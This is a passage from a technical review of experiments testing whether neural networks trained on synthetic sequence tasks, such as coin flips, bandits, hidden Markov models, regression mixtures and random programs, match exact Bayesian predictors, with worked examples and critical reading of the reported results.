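The other four tasks are two-armed bandits. At each step the network pulls one of two levers with unknown average rewards and observes the reward. It has to balance pulling the lever that has given the better rewards so far against learning more about the other. Training maximises reward instead of minimising log loss, and the target is the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, with later rewards discounted. The exact solution uses each lever's past rewards to compute a number called the Gittins index, then pulls the lever with the higher index. The index includes the value of what further pulls would reveal. Sometimes both choices are equally good, as on the first pull when the levers have the same prior, so Mikulik and colleagues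 compared total rewards, not individual choices. After 100 million training steps, the networks got almost exactly as much reward as the optimal policy.

At regular intervals during training, they also measured how much each network's behaviour differed from that of the other nine and from the Bayes predictor, then plotted the results on a map in which similar predictors lie close together. The ten networks were scattered at first, but all of them ended up near the Bayes predictor. Forecasts at different steps of the episode improved at different stages of training. The trained networks also predicted well on episodes of 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted at most 20.

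Feed-forward networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse than the LSTMs, as expected from the memory theorem. With a window as long as the whole episode, they nearly caught up on some tasks but levelled off below the LSTMs on others, where missing observations cannot explain the remaining shortfall.

One reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, asked why anyone would expect the LSTMs to fail on such straightforward problems. Another found the number of training runs "eye-watering" for such simple functions. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but doubted that analytically solvable tasks resemble problems of real significance. The results support convergence from many starting points on tasks where a few totals contain all the useful information, but they give little reason to expect the same on tasks like the fixed parity.

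### Whether one machine can simulate the other

Two predictors may give the same forecasts and arrive at them differently. To compare the computations, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. Both predictors are state machines: one rule turns the current state and the next observation into a new state, and another turns the state into an output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from the states of N to the states of M that meets two conditions:

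- For every sequence of inputs, translating N's successive states with φ gives the states that M itself passes through on those inputs.
- From the translated state, M produces the same outputs as N does from the original state.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Even for a coin, translation may work in only one direction. After heads, tails, heads, the Bayes predictor has totals of 3 and 2, and it has the same totals after tails, heads, heads. A network might also store the order of the flips and so be in a different state after each sequence. Its states can then be translated into totals, but not the reverse, since a single pair of totals would have to map to two network states. After 20 flips there are 21 possible pairs of totals and more than a million possible histories.

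The match is only approximate, so the researchers trained a small network with three hidden layers to serve as φ. Before fitting it, they reduced the LSTM's state to its two to four main directions of variation, the same number as the Bayes predictor's totals. These directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained LSTMs' states. The researchers then fitted φ on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500. The state error is the mean squared distance between the translated state and the actual one. The output error is the difference in forecasts, or in rewards for bandits, when a machine works from the translated state.

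When Mikulik and colleagues translated network states into Bayesian ones, both errors were low. When they translated Bayesian states into network states, the output error was sometimes substantial. They suspect that the LSTMs keep distinctions the task does not require, such as the order of the flips. Log loss does not directly penalize such distinctions if the forecasts are right.

The state error was often no lower for trained networks than for untrained ones, probably because of a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every history, so its state still contains the whole history, and a flexible φ can recover the number of heads from it. Low state error when translating from network to Bayes therefore shows that the totals can be recovered from the network's state, not that the network computes or uses them. Another reviewer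 raised the related concern that the fitted map might account for the structural findings.

The output error partly guards against this, but it can be low even when the translated state is one the network never reaches. Suppose a network's state is a list of the flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best single translation of two heads and one tail is the average of the three possible lists, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which never occurs because every entry must be 0 or 1. If the network forecasts by adding up the list, it still gives the right answer from there. The forecast would be wrong only if it depended on the list in a more complicated way.

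Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test on a wider set of decision tasks, using histories generated by the optimal policy instead of by the network. They also found the reservoir effect. On a two-armed bandit with 40 steps, recurrent networks achieved nearly the optimal return with training only on reward. But the state error was 0.012 when φ translated their recurrent states into Bayesian ones, and 0.114 when Bayesian states were translated into recurrent ones.

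Kuo and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next observation and reward, with a narrow layer between the recurrent part and the part that chooses actions. In this layer, the error from Bayes to network was 0.008, against 0.054 in the matching layer of the reward-only networks. A narrow layer alone therefore does not produce compact states. The prediction loss and a penalty on storing unnecessary information together brought the network's states much closer to the Bayesian ones.

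The difference also showed in behaviour on one of their tasks, the oracle bandit, which has eleven levers and lasts six steps. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good lever's number, so a payoff of 0.3 identifies lever 3. The best policy pulls the eleventh lever once and the good one five times, for an average total of 25.55, whereas searching for the good lever by trial and error would earn 14.4 on average. Networks trained only on reward learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but then did not use the payoff consistently. Networks with the prediction loss found the optimal policy. Since the two kinds of network have nearly the same architecture, the shortfall looks like optimisation error, even though the task has only ten possible answers.

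### Coins that change without warning

In the tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, the coin stays the same for the whole episode, and every flip counts equally. Genewein and colleagues (2023) had the source switch coins at times hidden from the network, so a good forecast depends on how many of the earlier flips still apply. They judged the trained networks against exact algorithms that data-compression researchers had developed for such sources.

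The simplest is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which forecasts heads with probability

(heads + ½)/(flips + 1).

This is the Bayes predictor for a single coin whose bias comes from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, a prior that favours biases near 0 and 1. After three heads and one tail, the exact forecast for heads under this prior is 0.70, which was slightly wrong under the uniform prior.

The KT estimator weights all past flips equally, so it predicts poorly when the coin's bias changes. If the source alternates between long stretches with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the forecast drifts towards 1/2. It then loses about 0.278 bits per flip compared with a predictor that knows the current bias, or about 71 bits over 256 flips. A variant called the KT Oracle is told when each switch happens and restarts its count. On a stretch of n flips, the KT estimator's regret is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits,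 so the oracle's regret over four stretches of 64 flips is at most 16 bits. If the biases are drawn from the Beta(½, ½) prior, no predictor that has to infer the switches can do better than the oracle on average.

Partition tree weighting (PTW) does infer them. It averages over many ways of cutting the sequence into stretches, each with its own coin. For a block x whose length is a power of two, the probability it assigns is

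P(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ P(first half of x) · P(second half of x),

where KT(x) is the probability that the KT estimator gives the whole block. The first term assumes one coin throughout, and the second allows a new coin at the midpoint and, by the same rule, further switches inside each half. A block of a single flip cannot be cut further, and its probability is simply KT(x).

Suppose a sequence of four flips begins with heads, heads, tails. The KT estimator gives the last flip a 0.625 probability of heads. If the coin changed after the second flip, an oracle that knew this would restart the estimator there and forecast 0.25. PTW takes a weighted average over both possibilities and three finer ways of splitting the sequence, and forecasts 0.446.

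The recursion takes little computation because the algorithm keeps only one unfinished block of each size, so its work per flip grows with log₂ n. The drawback is an unusual prior, which places switches at halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Half of the 256-flip sequences drawn from this prior have a new coin exactly in the middle. After 127 heads in a row, PTW predicts another head with probability 0.996. After 128, the probability falls to 0.83, because PTW now assigns a probability of about one third to a new coin of unknown bias. A network that matched the Bayes predictor for this prior would have to reproduce this drop, so it would need to track its position in the sequence as well as the flips.

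Frans Willems's linear method (LIN) allows a switch at any time. It keeps a hypothesis for every flip at which the current stretch might have begun, makes a KT forecast for each, and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. Its prior gives a switch a probability of about 1/(2m) after m flips with the same coin, so a switch becomes less likely the longer a stretch lasts. The method is called linear because the number of hypotheses grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the length.

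Genewein and colleagues drew the training sequences from the prior that PTW or LIN assumes, so the corresponding algorithm was the exact Bayes predictor for those sequences. They measured each network's regret relative to a predictor given every coin's bias and every switching time, and compared it with the exact algorithm's regret. Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers all learned to approximate these algorithms accurately. Their forecasts behaved as if the networks averaged over both the unknown switching times and the unknown biases.

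This is stronger evidence than the results for fixed coins, because a few totals are no longer enough to make the optimal forecast. LIN keeps more counts with every flip, while a recurrent network has a fixed-size state and must compress them. The networks still came close, which means that most of those counts matter little to the forecast. Later work extends the question from prediction to action. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* proves that transformers can approximate strategies that achieve nearly optimal regret in changing environments, and reports experiments in which they matched or outperformed expert algorithms.

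### Bijections and hidden Markov models

A switching coin is a simple source with a changing hidden state. Hidden Markov models are more general sources of this kind. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and on a task of pure elimination.

In the elimination task, every sequence has its own random bijection, a one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The Bayes predictor assigns equal probability to each output that has not yet appeared. Before the k-th pair there are 21 − k of these, so the entropy of the forecast, a measure of its uncertainty, is log₂(21 − k) bits. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible bijections, too many for the network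 to memorise.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly measure the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and the entropy of the exact forecast. On 2,000 new bijections, this difference was 0.003 bits for a transformer with 2.67 million parameters.

Each hidden Markov model in their second task has five hidden states and five observable symbols. Every sequence has newly drawn probabilities for moving between states and for emitting symbols, and a header at the start of the input gives them to the network. The network therefore has to read the model from the header, rather than learn it from the observations, and then track the hidden state, a problem known as Bayesian filtering.

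The forward algorithm, the usual belief update for a hidden Markov model, solves this exactly. It uses the transition probabilities to project the current beliefs about the hidden state one step ahead, then reweights each state by the probability of the next symbol given that state.

Suppose a source has two hidden states, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. Each is equally likely at the start, and the source switches coins with probability 0.1 after each flip. If the first flip is heads, the belief in the 0.8 coin rises to 0.8. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.74, so the forecast for another head is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the second flip is tails, the belief falls to 0.416, then rises to 0.433 after allowing for another switch, and the next forecast for heads is 0.460.

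A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.0288 bits at 50. Randomly relabelling the hidden states made almost no difference, so the network did not rely on particular labels having fixed meanings. Results were similar across five training runs.

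Agarwal and colleagues interpret the longer sequences as strong evidence that the transformer learned one update rule that works at any position, since they see no jump in the error at position 20, but their averages allow a less favourable reading. If the transformer processes sequences from left to right, extending a sequence doesn't change its forecasts at the first 20 positions. The error must then average about 0.037 bits over positions 21 to 30, roughly 500 times the level within the training length, and about 0.053 bits over positions 31 to 50. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore comes soon after the training length ends, even if the curve has no visible break. The transformer learned something that still works fairly well beyond the training length, but less precisely, whereas an exact forward algorithm would remain exact at any length.

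A model can be accurate at the training length and still do badly on longer sequences. A variant with attention switched off in the top two layers had an entropy error of 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, the training length, but 0.555 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the maximum entropy for five symbols is 2.32 bits.

### What an entropy error measures

Entropy measures only how spread out a forecast is, so a network can match the exact forecast's entropy while favouring the wrong outcomes. In the two-coin example, the exact forecast for a second head is 0.644. A network that forecast 0.356 would have an entropy error of zero, but its expected log loss would be 0.246 bits too high. With a bijection, when ten outputs have appeared and ten remain, a network that spread its probability evenly over the ten already used would have the correct entropy but infinite log loss.

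Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching the entropy is necessary but not sufficient for Bayes-optimal prediction, since a wrong distribution can have the right entropy. They argue that the structure of their tasks and training on log loss make such coincidences unlikely. This is reasonable, because training to lower log loss pushes a network away from wrong distributions.

The two measures also differ in scale. In the earlier coin example, forecasting 0.70 instead of 0.667 changes the entropy by 0.037 bits but raises the expected loss by only 0.0037 bits. For small forecast errors, the entropy usually changes in proportion to the error, and the expected loss in proportion to its square. So an entropy error of 0.049 bits can accompany a much smaller gap to Bayes. The gap can also be much larger if the forecast favours the wrong outcomes.

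For this reason Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. On bijections, the KL divergence was 0.00082 nats (0.0012 bits) for inputs not seen before in the sequence. For hidden Markov models they report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These two numbers are incompatible, because by Pinsker's inequality an average divergence that small limits the average total variation distance to about 0.0074. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the forecast in this task is of the next symbol or the current hidden state. So the direct evidence that the transformer's forecasts match the exact distribution is weaker for hidden Markov models than the tiny entropy error suggests.

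A further test used Bayesian linear regression with three weights and six examples, with networks that output probabilities for 41 bins. The transformer's KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive was 0.034 nats (0.049 bits), compared with 0.22 nats for a feed-forward network of equal size. This divergence directly measures the gap to Bayes-optimal prediction, and the transformer's gap is not negligible.

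### Comparing architectures

Agarwal and colleagues trained four architectures on the bijections, the hidden Markov models, and a recall task in which the network has to find a cue's partner among pairs it saw earlier.

| Architecture | Entropy error on bijections (bits) | Entropy error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
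| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

They attribute the pattern to differences in three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying beliefs forward as a hidden state changes, and looking up earlier items by content. On their account, transformers have all three, Mamba lacks full lookup, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and feed-forward networks have none.

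The transformer's 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits of the other transformer, which has about the same number of parameters but was tuned for the task. Mamba and the transformer in the table differ only by a factor of two, so Mamba's lead depends on which transformer it is compared with. Because a transformer of about the same size did so much better, representation error can hardly be the main cause of the 0.049 bits, unless some difference in design matters a great deal.

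The result for LSTMs also calls for caution, because recurrent networks have done well on related tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that LSTMs did no better than the feed-forward network on hidden Markov models, and conclude that, under their training procedure, LSTMs did not learn to carry beliefs forward. But the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues tracked coins that changed without warning, which requires carrying beliefs forward. The plain recurrent networks of Kuo and colleagues earned near-optimal rewards when they had to work out from unreliable sounds which of two doors hid a tiger, even though the tiger sometimes moved. They fell short only in the hardest version, with a moving tiger and the least reliable sounds. Hu and colleagues found that recurrent networks did better than transformers on other hidden Markov models.

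One difference is that Agarwal and colleagues give the network new transition probabilities in a header for each sequence, so it must store them and multiply its beliefs by them at every step. In the experiments with switching coins and tigers, the rules for how the hidden state changes are the same in every sequence, so training can build them into the weights. LSTMs may have failed at storing and applying the new probabilities rather than at tracking a hidden state. Training them on one fixed hidden Markov model, with no header, would distinguish between these explanations.

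## Sources with hidden structure, mixtures of families, and random programs

In most of the tasks so far, every sequence comes from the same kind of source, and the network only has to infer its parameters. When the training data mix several families of sources, the network must also infer which family it faces. The Bayes predictor handles both at once. Its forecast after a context c is

Σ P(family | c) · (posterior predictive for that family), summed over the families.

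The weights P(family | c) follow from Bayes' rule and usually shift gradually as the evidence grows, so the predictor never has to pick a single family.

### Mixtures of regression families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested whether transformers behave in this way. Their simplest design uses two families of noise-free linear regression with ten weights, and each family supplies half of the training sequences. The first weight is always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, while the remaining nine are standard normal in both.

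Suppose the first input in the first example is 1, the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9, and the value is 3. In the family with weight 3, the value is normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 9. In the other family, the mean is −3. The observed value is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in the family with weight 3, which gets a posterior probability of 0.88. The Bayes predictor estimates the first weight as 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 = 2.28.

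The error of a 12-layer transformer almost exactly matched that of the Bayes predictor at every prompt length, whichever family the examples came from. Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree, so Panwar and colleagues also gave the transformer 20 new inputs after the same examples and solved for the weight vector that would produce its outputs. This vector was also almost identical to the Bayes estimate at every length.

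They then built prompts in which the first input was always 0, so the examples carried no information about the family. The implied first weight stayed near 0. When two thirds of the training sequences came from the family with weight 3, the implied weight started at about 1, which is (2/3) × 3 − (1/3) × 3. If the network had first identified the family and then solved the regression problem, the implied weight would have been 3 or −3.

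For more varied mixtures, such as decision trees with small neural networks, the Bayes predictor requires too much computation. Panwar and colleagues instead compared a network trained on the mixture with networks each trained on a single family. The mixture-trained network did about as well with enough examples in the prompt, though it was sometimes slightly worse with only a few. A Bayes predictor for the mixture would also need examples to identify the family, so this comparison can't show whether it would have done better than the mixture-trained network.

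The network at first failed on one mixture, which combined ordinary linear functions of 20 inputs with sparse ones that have only three non-zero weights. It used ordinary least squares for both. The outputs have a variance of 20 in the ordinary family and 3 in the sparse one, so mistakes on sparse functions added little to the squared error. The network learned both families when Panwar and colleagues raised the share of sparse functions to 87 per cent or rescaled the outputs to equal variance. Since the same architecture could handle these very similar mixtures, optimisation error is a likelier cause of the original failure than a limit of the architecture. The difference in variance even helps the Bayes predictor distinguish the families.

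The prior also explains a preference for low frequencies that one might otherwise attribute to the architecture. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ten families of periodic functions, where the functions in family M are sums of waves with frequencies 1 to M. Frequency 1 occurs in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one, and with few examples the network favoured low frequencies. A network trained on a single family with all ten frequencies had no such preference, and one trained on a mixture rich in high frequencies favoured those. However, training on the high-frequency mixture was slower with frequencies up to 5 and failed with frequencies up to 10. The prior determines which functions the Bayes predictor favours, but it doesn't explain why the high-frequency mixture is harder to learn than the low-frequency one.

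Larger networks came closer to the exact solution on several single families. For functions built from Haar wavelets (small step functions), the standard 12-layer transformer had a squared error of 0.18 after 32 examples. A wider, 24-layer network reached 0.07, the same as the Bayes predictor. On regression with a fixed set of random cosine features, the transformer did well on inputs with one or four dimensions. With ten dimensions, it was far worse than the exact solution and hardly improved after about 15 examples.

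### Markov sources with hidden structure

Squared error tests only the posterior mean. Feder and Urbanke compared losses in bits, on Markov chains in which what follows one symbol gives information about what follows others. In their product sources, each symbol stands for a pair (u, v), and u and v follow separate, independent Markov chains. If u and v each have eight values, an ordinary chain over the 64 possible symbols has 64 × 63 = 4,032 free parameters, but the two small chains together have only 112. A predictor that uses this structure can therefore learn a new source from far fewer observations.

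The transition probabilities come from a prior with a level L, which Feder and Urbanke call the depth of the source. To draw the next-symbol probabilities for a given symbol, one multiplies L random probability vectors entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one. For example, at level 2, the vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give (0.73, 0.22, 0.05). At level 0 all symbols are equally likely, and higher levels concentrate the probability on fewer symbols.

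When the table that assigns symbols to pairs is the same in all sequences, the network can learn it during training. In this setting, the gap between two-layer transformers and the Bayes-optimal predictor was largest after 32 symbols, at 0.124 bits per symbol, and was less than 0.01 bits after 1,024 symbols. Four-layer transformers with the same amount of training reduced the largest gap to 0.044 bits in one run and 0.049 bits in the other.

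The task is much harder when every sequence has its own table. Feder and Urbanke used a smaller source for this case, with two values of u and eight of v, but there are still 259,459,200 essentially different ways to assign the 16 symbols to pairs. The Bayes predictor averages over all of them. Not knowing the table can add at most log₂ 259,459,200 = 27.95 bits to its loss over a whole sequence, and it actually added 27.50 bits over 1,024 predictions.

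| Layers | Training sequences (millions) | Regret after 1,024 symbols, two runs (bits) | Total gap to Bayes over the sequence, two runs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.109 and 0.075 | 94 and 56 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Bayes predictor | – | 0.038 | 0 |

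A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 symbols as an ordinary Markov chain has a regret of 0.124 bits at the same point. The two-layer networks did about as well, so they had gained little or nothing from the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks had clearly found it. Their largest gaps, 0.025 and 0.022 bits, came after 256 symbols. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the average over tables is hardest to imitate at that point because the evidence has narrowed down the possible tables, but not yet to a single one.

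They attribute the two-layer networks' shortfall to limited capacity, since four times as much training reduced the final gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits in the first run. But the four-layer results suggest that a gap can persist despite more training even when capacity is not the main cause. In the first run, four times as much training reduced the four-layer gap only from 0.071 to 0.069 bits, yet the same architecture reached 0.019 bits in the second run, from different random starting weights. At least 0.05 bits of the first run's gap therefore cannot be representation error.

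In another source, which has 64 symbols, each sequence has one base distribution that shapes all its transition probabilities. The r-th most common symbol has a base probability proportional to 1/r^α, and each sequence has its own α and its own ranking of the symbols. Each row of the transition matrix holds the probabilities after a given symbol, and is the base distribution multiplied by a random vector from level L and rescaled. Every observation therefore gives information about the base distribution, and so about all the other rows. Two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.22 bits, while eight-layer networks with more training had gaps below 0.007 bits at every level and context length tested.

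Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on an equal mixture of three families with 64 symbols: product sources with a fixed table, shared-base sources, and sources with a uniform base. After four symbols, two-layer networks had gaps of 0.020 and 0.019 bits, and four-layer networks had gaps of 0.005 and 0.003. This tests only the start of inferring the family, because by then not knowing it has added just 0.18 bits to the Bayes predictor's total loss, out of a possible log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. A shared-base source and a uniform-base source can have the same transition probabilities, so for some sources even unlimited data would not reveal the family, and a network would be wrong to always settle on one.

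### Four predictions from the prior

A network with a small average gap under the training prior may still be far from Bayes-optimal on unusual sequences. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how the Bayes predictor would behave in four special situations and tested the trained networks in them without changing the networks' weights.

The first is a source that breaks the assumed structure. They took networks trained on product sources with a fixed table and randomly relabelled the 64 symbols of the test source. Read with the old table, u and v no longer follow independent chains. The Bayes predictor still multiplies a forecast for u by a forecast for v, because its prior allows nothing else. With unlimited data, the best it can do is learn how the next u depends on the current u, and the next v on the current v. Writing u′ and v′ for the next values and H for entropy, its regret approaches

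H(u′ | u) + H(v′ | v) − H(u′, v′ | u, v).

For instance, a source that cycles through the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is fully predictable. The second digit alternates, so the Bayes predictor learns it. The first digit repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, so given only its previous value, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor therefore loses 1 bit per symbol however long the sequence is.

For relabelled sources with both chains at level 4, the formula gives an average of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the regret was 2.299 bits for the Bayes predictor and 2.309 for a two-layer transformer. A predictor for ordinary Markov chains would eventually learn such a source, so the transformer's persistent error is good evidence that its weights encoded the product structure. The agreement was weaker after 32 symbols, when the two-layer transformer's regret was 0.209 bits above the Bayes predictor's and a four-layer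 transformer's was 0.062 bits above.

The second prediction is for a source in which one or both chains switch to new transition probabilities after 256 symbols. The true probabilities and the Bayes forecast each factor into a part for u and a part for v, so the KL divergence between them is the sum of the divergences for the parts. Let a be the regret from an unchanged chain and b the regret from a changed one. The total regret is 2a if neither chain changes, a + b if one does and 2b if both do, so the extra regret is b − a for one change and exactly twice that for two.

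After 1,024 symbols at level 4, the transformer had needed 0.1725 extra bits per symbol for one change and 0.350 for two, close to the predicted 0.345. That prediction is twice the transformer's own figure for one change, so the prior determines only the factor of two. As Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show this doubling. The regrets after two changes are stronger evidence because they nearly matched, at 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayes predictor.

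Such agreement outside the prior is not guaranteed. Feder and Urbanke tested a network trained on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. In the test sequence, which the training prior almost never produces, the bias jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. At flip 228, the network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayes predictor's.

The remaining two predictions concern sequences from the training family, where a small gap already limits how much the transformer and the Bayes predictor can differ. When a symbol appears for the first time, the sequence contains no examples of what follows it. In a shared-base source, the Bayes predictor can still use the base distribution it has inferred from the rest of the sequence. At level 1, after 64 symbols, this makes its loss 0.799 bits lower than the 6 bits of a uniform forecast. The eight-layer transformer's loss was 0.793 bits lower. If the base is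 uniform and known, symmetry makes the uniform forecast optimal, and the loss of a transformer trained on that family was about 0.0004 bits higher. Forecasting from symbol counts would have added 0.337 bits.

When a symbol appears again, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it before. This copying helps only if different symbols have different successors. At level 0 of the shared-base source, all symbols have the same transition probabilities, so their order contains no information. The Bayes predictor doesn't know the level and gives some weight to higher ones, so at level 0 it does slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that uses only symbol frequencies. It should do better than that predictor at higher levels.

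To measure the same effect in transformers, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks. One network saw ordinary sequences, and the other saw the same sequences with every symbol after the first shuffled, so it could learn about frequencies but not copying. At level 3, after 64 symbols, the network trained on ordinary sequences beat the other by 0.263 bits, and the Bayes predictor beat its frequency-only counterpart by 0.262 bits. At level 0, after 16 symbols, the order-sensitive predictors did worse than their counterparts, by about 0.085 bits for the network and 0.064 bits for the Bayes predictor. The copying test covered only levels 0, 2 and 3, so it shows only roughly where the effect begins.

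Feder and Urbanke list several limits to their evidence. All the sources are synthetic, with at most 64 symbols, and the largest network has 26 million parameters. Some results rest on one training run, and all shared-base tests use α = 1. For the hidden table and the shared base, they changed model size, amount of training and learning-rate schedule at the same time. Comparing rows of the results table with equal numbers of sequences partly separates the effect of size from that of training, though the larger networks are both wider and deeper.

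### Context trees, algorithmic tasks and random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, moved towards the broadest prior, Solomonoff's mixture over computer programs. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an external stack or tape, and transformers, each in three sizes and from three random starts. The training sequences were 256 symbols long and came from three kinds of generator. They could compute the Bayes predictor exactly for only one of these kinds.

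That generator is the context tree. It produces binary sequences in which the number of past symbols that matter varies. A source might use one coin after a 0 but, after a 1, look one symbol further back to choose between two other coins. An exact algorithm, context tree weighting, averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth. For each context s, it combines two possibilities:

P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) · P(1s).

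KT(s) is the probability the KT estimator assigns to the symbols that followed s. The formula works like partition tree weighting, but its second term splits the data by the symbol one step further back instead of at the midpoint.

If the tree can look back at most one symbol, it can model the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, preceded by a 0, with either a single coin or two coins, one used after a 0 and the other after a 1. The sequence has probability 0.0049 under one coin and 0.0146 under two, so with equal priors the posterior odds are 3 to 1 for two coins. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 0.5 under one coin and 0.833 under two, so the Bayes forecast is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.833 = 0.75.

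With trees up to 24 symbols deep, the largest transformer matched the total regret of the exact algorithm, and the largest LSTM came close. Plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst, although the tape provides extra memory. Larger networks did better in every architecture, and small ones predicted well only when the tree or the relevant context was short. But average regret is weaker evidence about deep trees, because the prior strongly favours simple ones. Half of the sources are single coins, and about 70 per cent depend on at most the last two symbols.

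The second generator mixes 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. They come from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory needed to solve them. The correct answers are known, so one can measure regret against a predictor that is given the task, but Grau-Moya and colleagues did not compute the Bayes predictor for the mixture. If the tasks are equally common, the Bayes predictor, without being given the task, has a total regret of at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. Any regret beyond that is a shortfall relative to the Bayes predictor. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

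The third generator ran random programs on a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The programs used seven instructions that move a pointer, change a stored number, form loops or print. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps. With this limit, the Bayes predictor is computable in principle, but it would have to add up the probabilities of all programs that print the sequence so far.

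Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the Bayes predictor's loss. They took the program that produced each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits for each remaining instruction. For example, the four-instruction program +[.] stores a 1 and prints it forever, so the bound for a sequence of ones is 11.2 bits. Many other programs print the same sequence and add to its probability, so the predictor's true loss is lower by an unknown amount.

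All the networks beat this bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this significant because the bound uses the underlying program, which the networks never see. Beating the bound does not show how close the networks came to the Bayes predictor, because a network can beat a loose bound and still be far from optimal. The data were also mostly simple, with only about one program in 5,000 printing something irregular. A better way of sampling programs raised the proportion to 2.5 per cent, but the reported networks had not trained on those sequences.

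Transformers trained on random programs were slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks than a uniform guess, and LSTMs trained on the same data transferred best to context trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that an ideal learner would learn a version of Solomonoff's predictor from their data, but they call it "unrealistic" to assume that a network can represent this predictor and that training finds it.

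*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* is a later review article by five of the same researchers. One of its peer reviewers describes its core argument as the claim that next-token prediction on large, diverse datasets implicitly performs algorithmic compression and amortised Bayesian inference. The context-tree results support the Bayesian part of this argument in a case with an exact answer. The random programs provide weaker support. Their output has no entropy once the program is known, so a network's loss is the ideal predictor's regret plus the network's gap from that predictor, and nobody has computed how much each contributes.

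On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the ranking of architectures changed. LSTMs did best with all three generators. Transformers deteriorated soon after symbol 256 and often performed ten times worse than the other networks. The position encodings may be part of the cause, since they take unfamiliar values beyond the training length. When Panwar and colleagues removed them from transformers for linear regression, the networks performed much better on long prompts and almost as well on short ones.

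## Tasks on which training misses the Bayes predictor

Training sometimes misses the Bayes predictor by a wide margin, even when one can calculate that predictor by hand. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained transformers on several closely related tasks. The networks learned some almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

### Rotations and bijections

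Sixteen symbols, numbered 0 to 15, form a circle. A rotation moves every symbol the same number of places c, so it maps x to x + c modulo 16 (0 follows 15). There are 16 rotations and 16!, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, bijections. Half of the training sequences come from a random rotation and half from a random bijection. Each sequence has 15 input-output pairs with no repeated inputs, and the network predicts each output from the pairs before it.

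Suppose the first pair maps 3 to 8. Any first pair fits exactly one rotation, here c = 5, so it doesn't help distinguish a rotation from a random bijection. Suppose the second pair maps 10 to 15, which fits the same rotation. A rotation by 5 always gives this output, while a random bijection that fits the first pair gives it with probability 1/15, so the odds on a rotation are now 15 to 1. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14.

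| Matching pairs seen | Odds on a rotation | Posterior probability of a rotation | Bayes forecast for the output that the rotation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

A single pair that doesn't fit reduces the probability of a rotation to zero.

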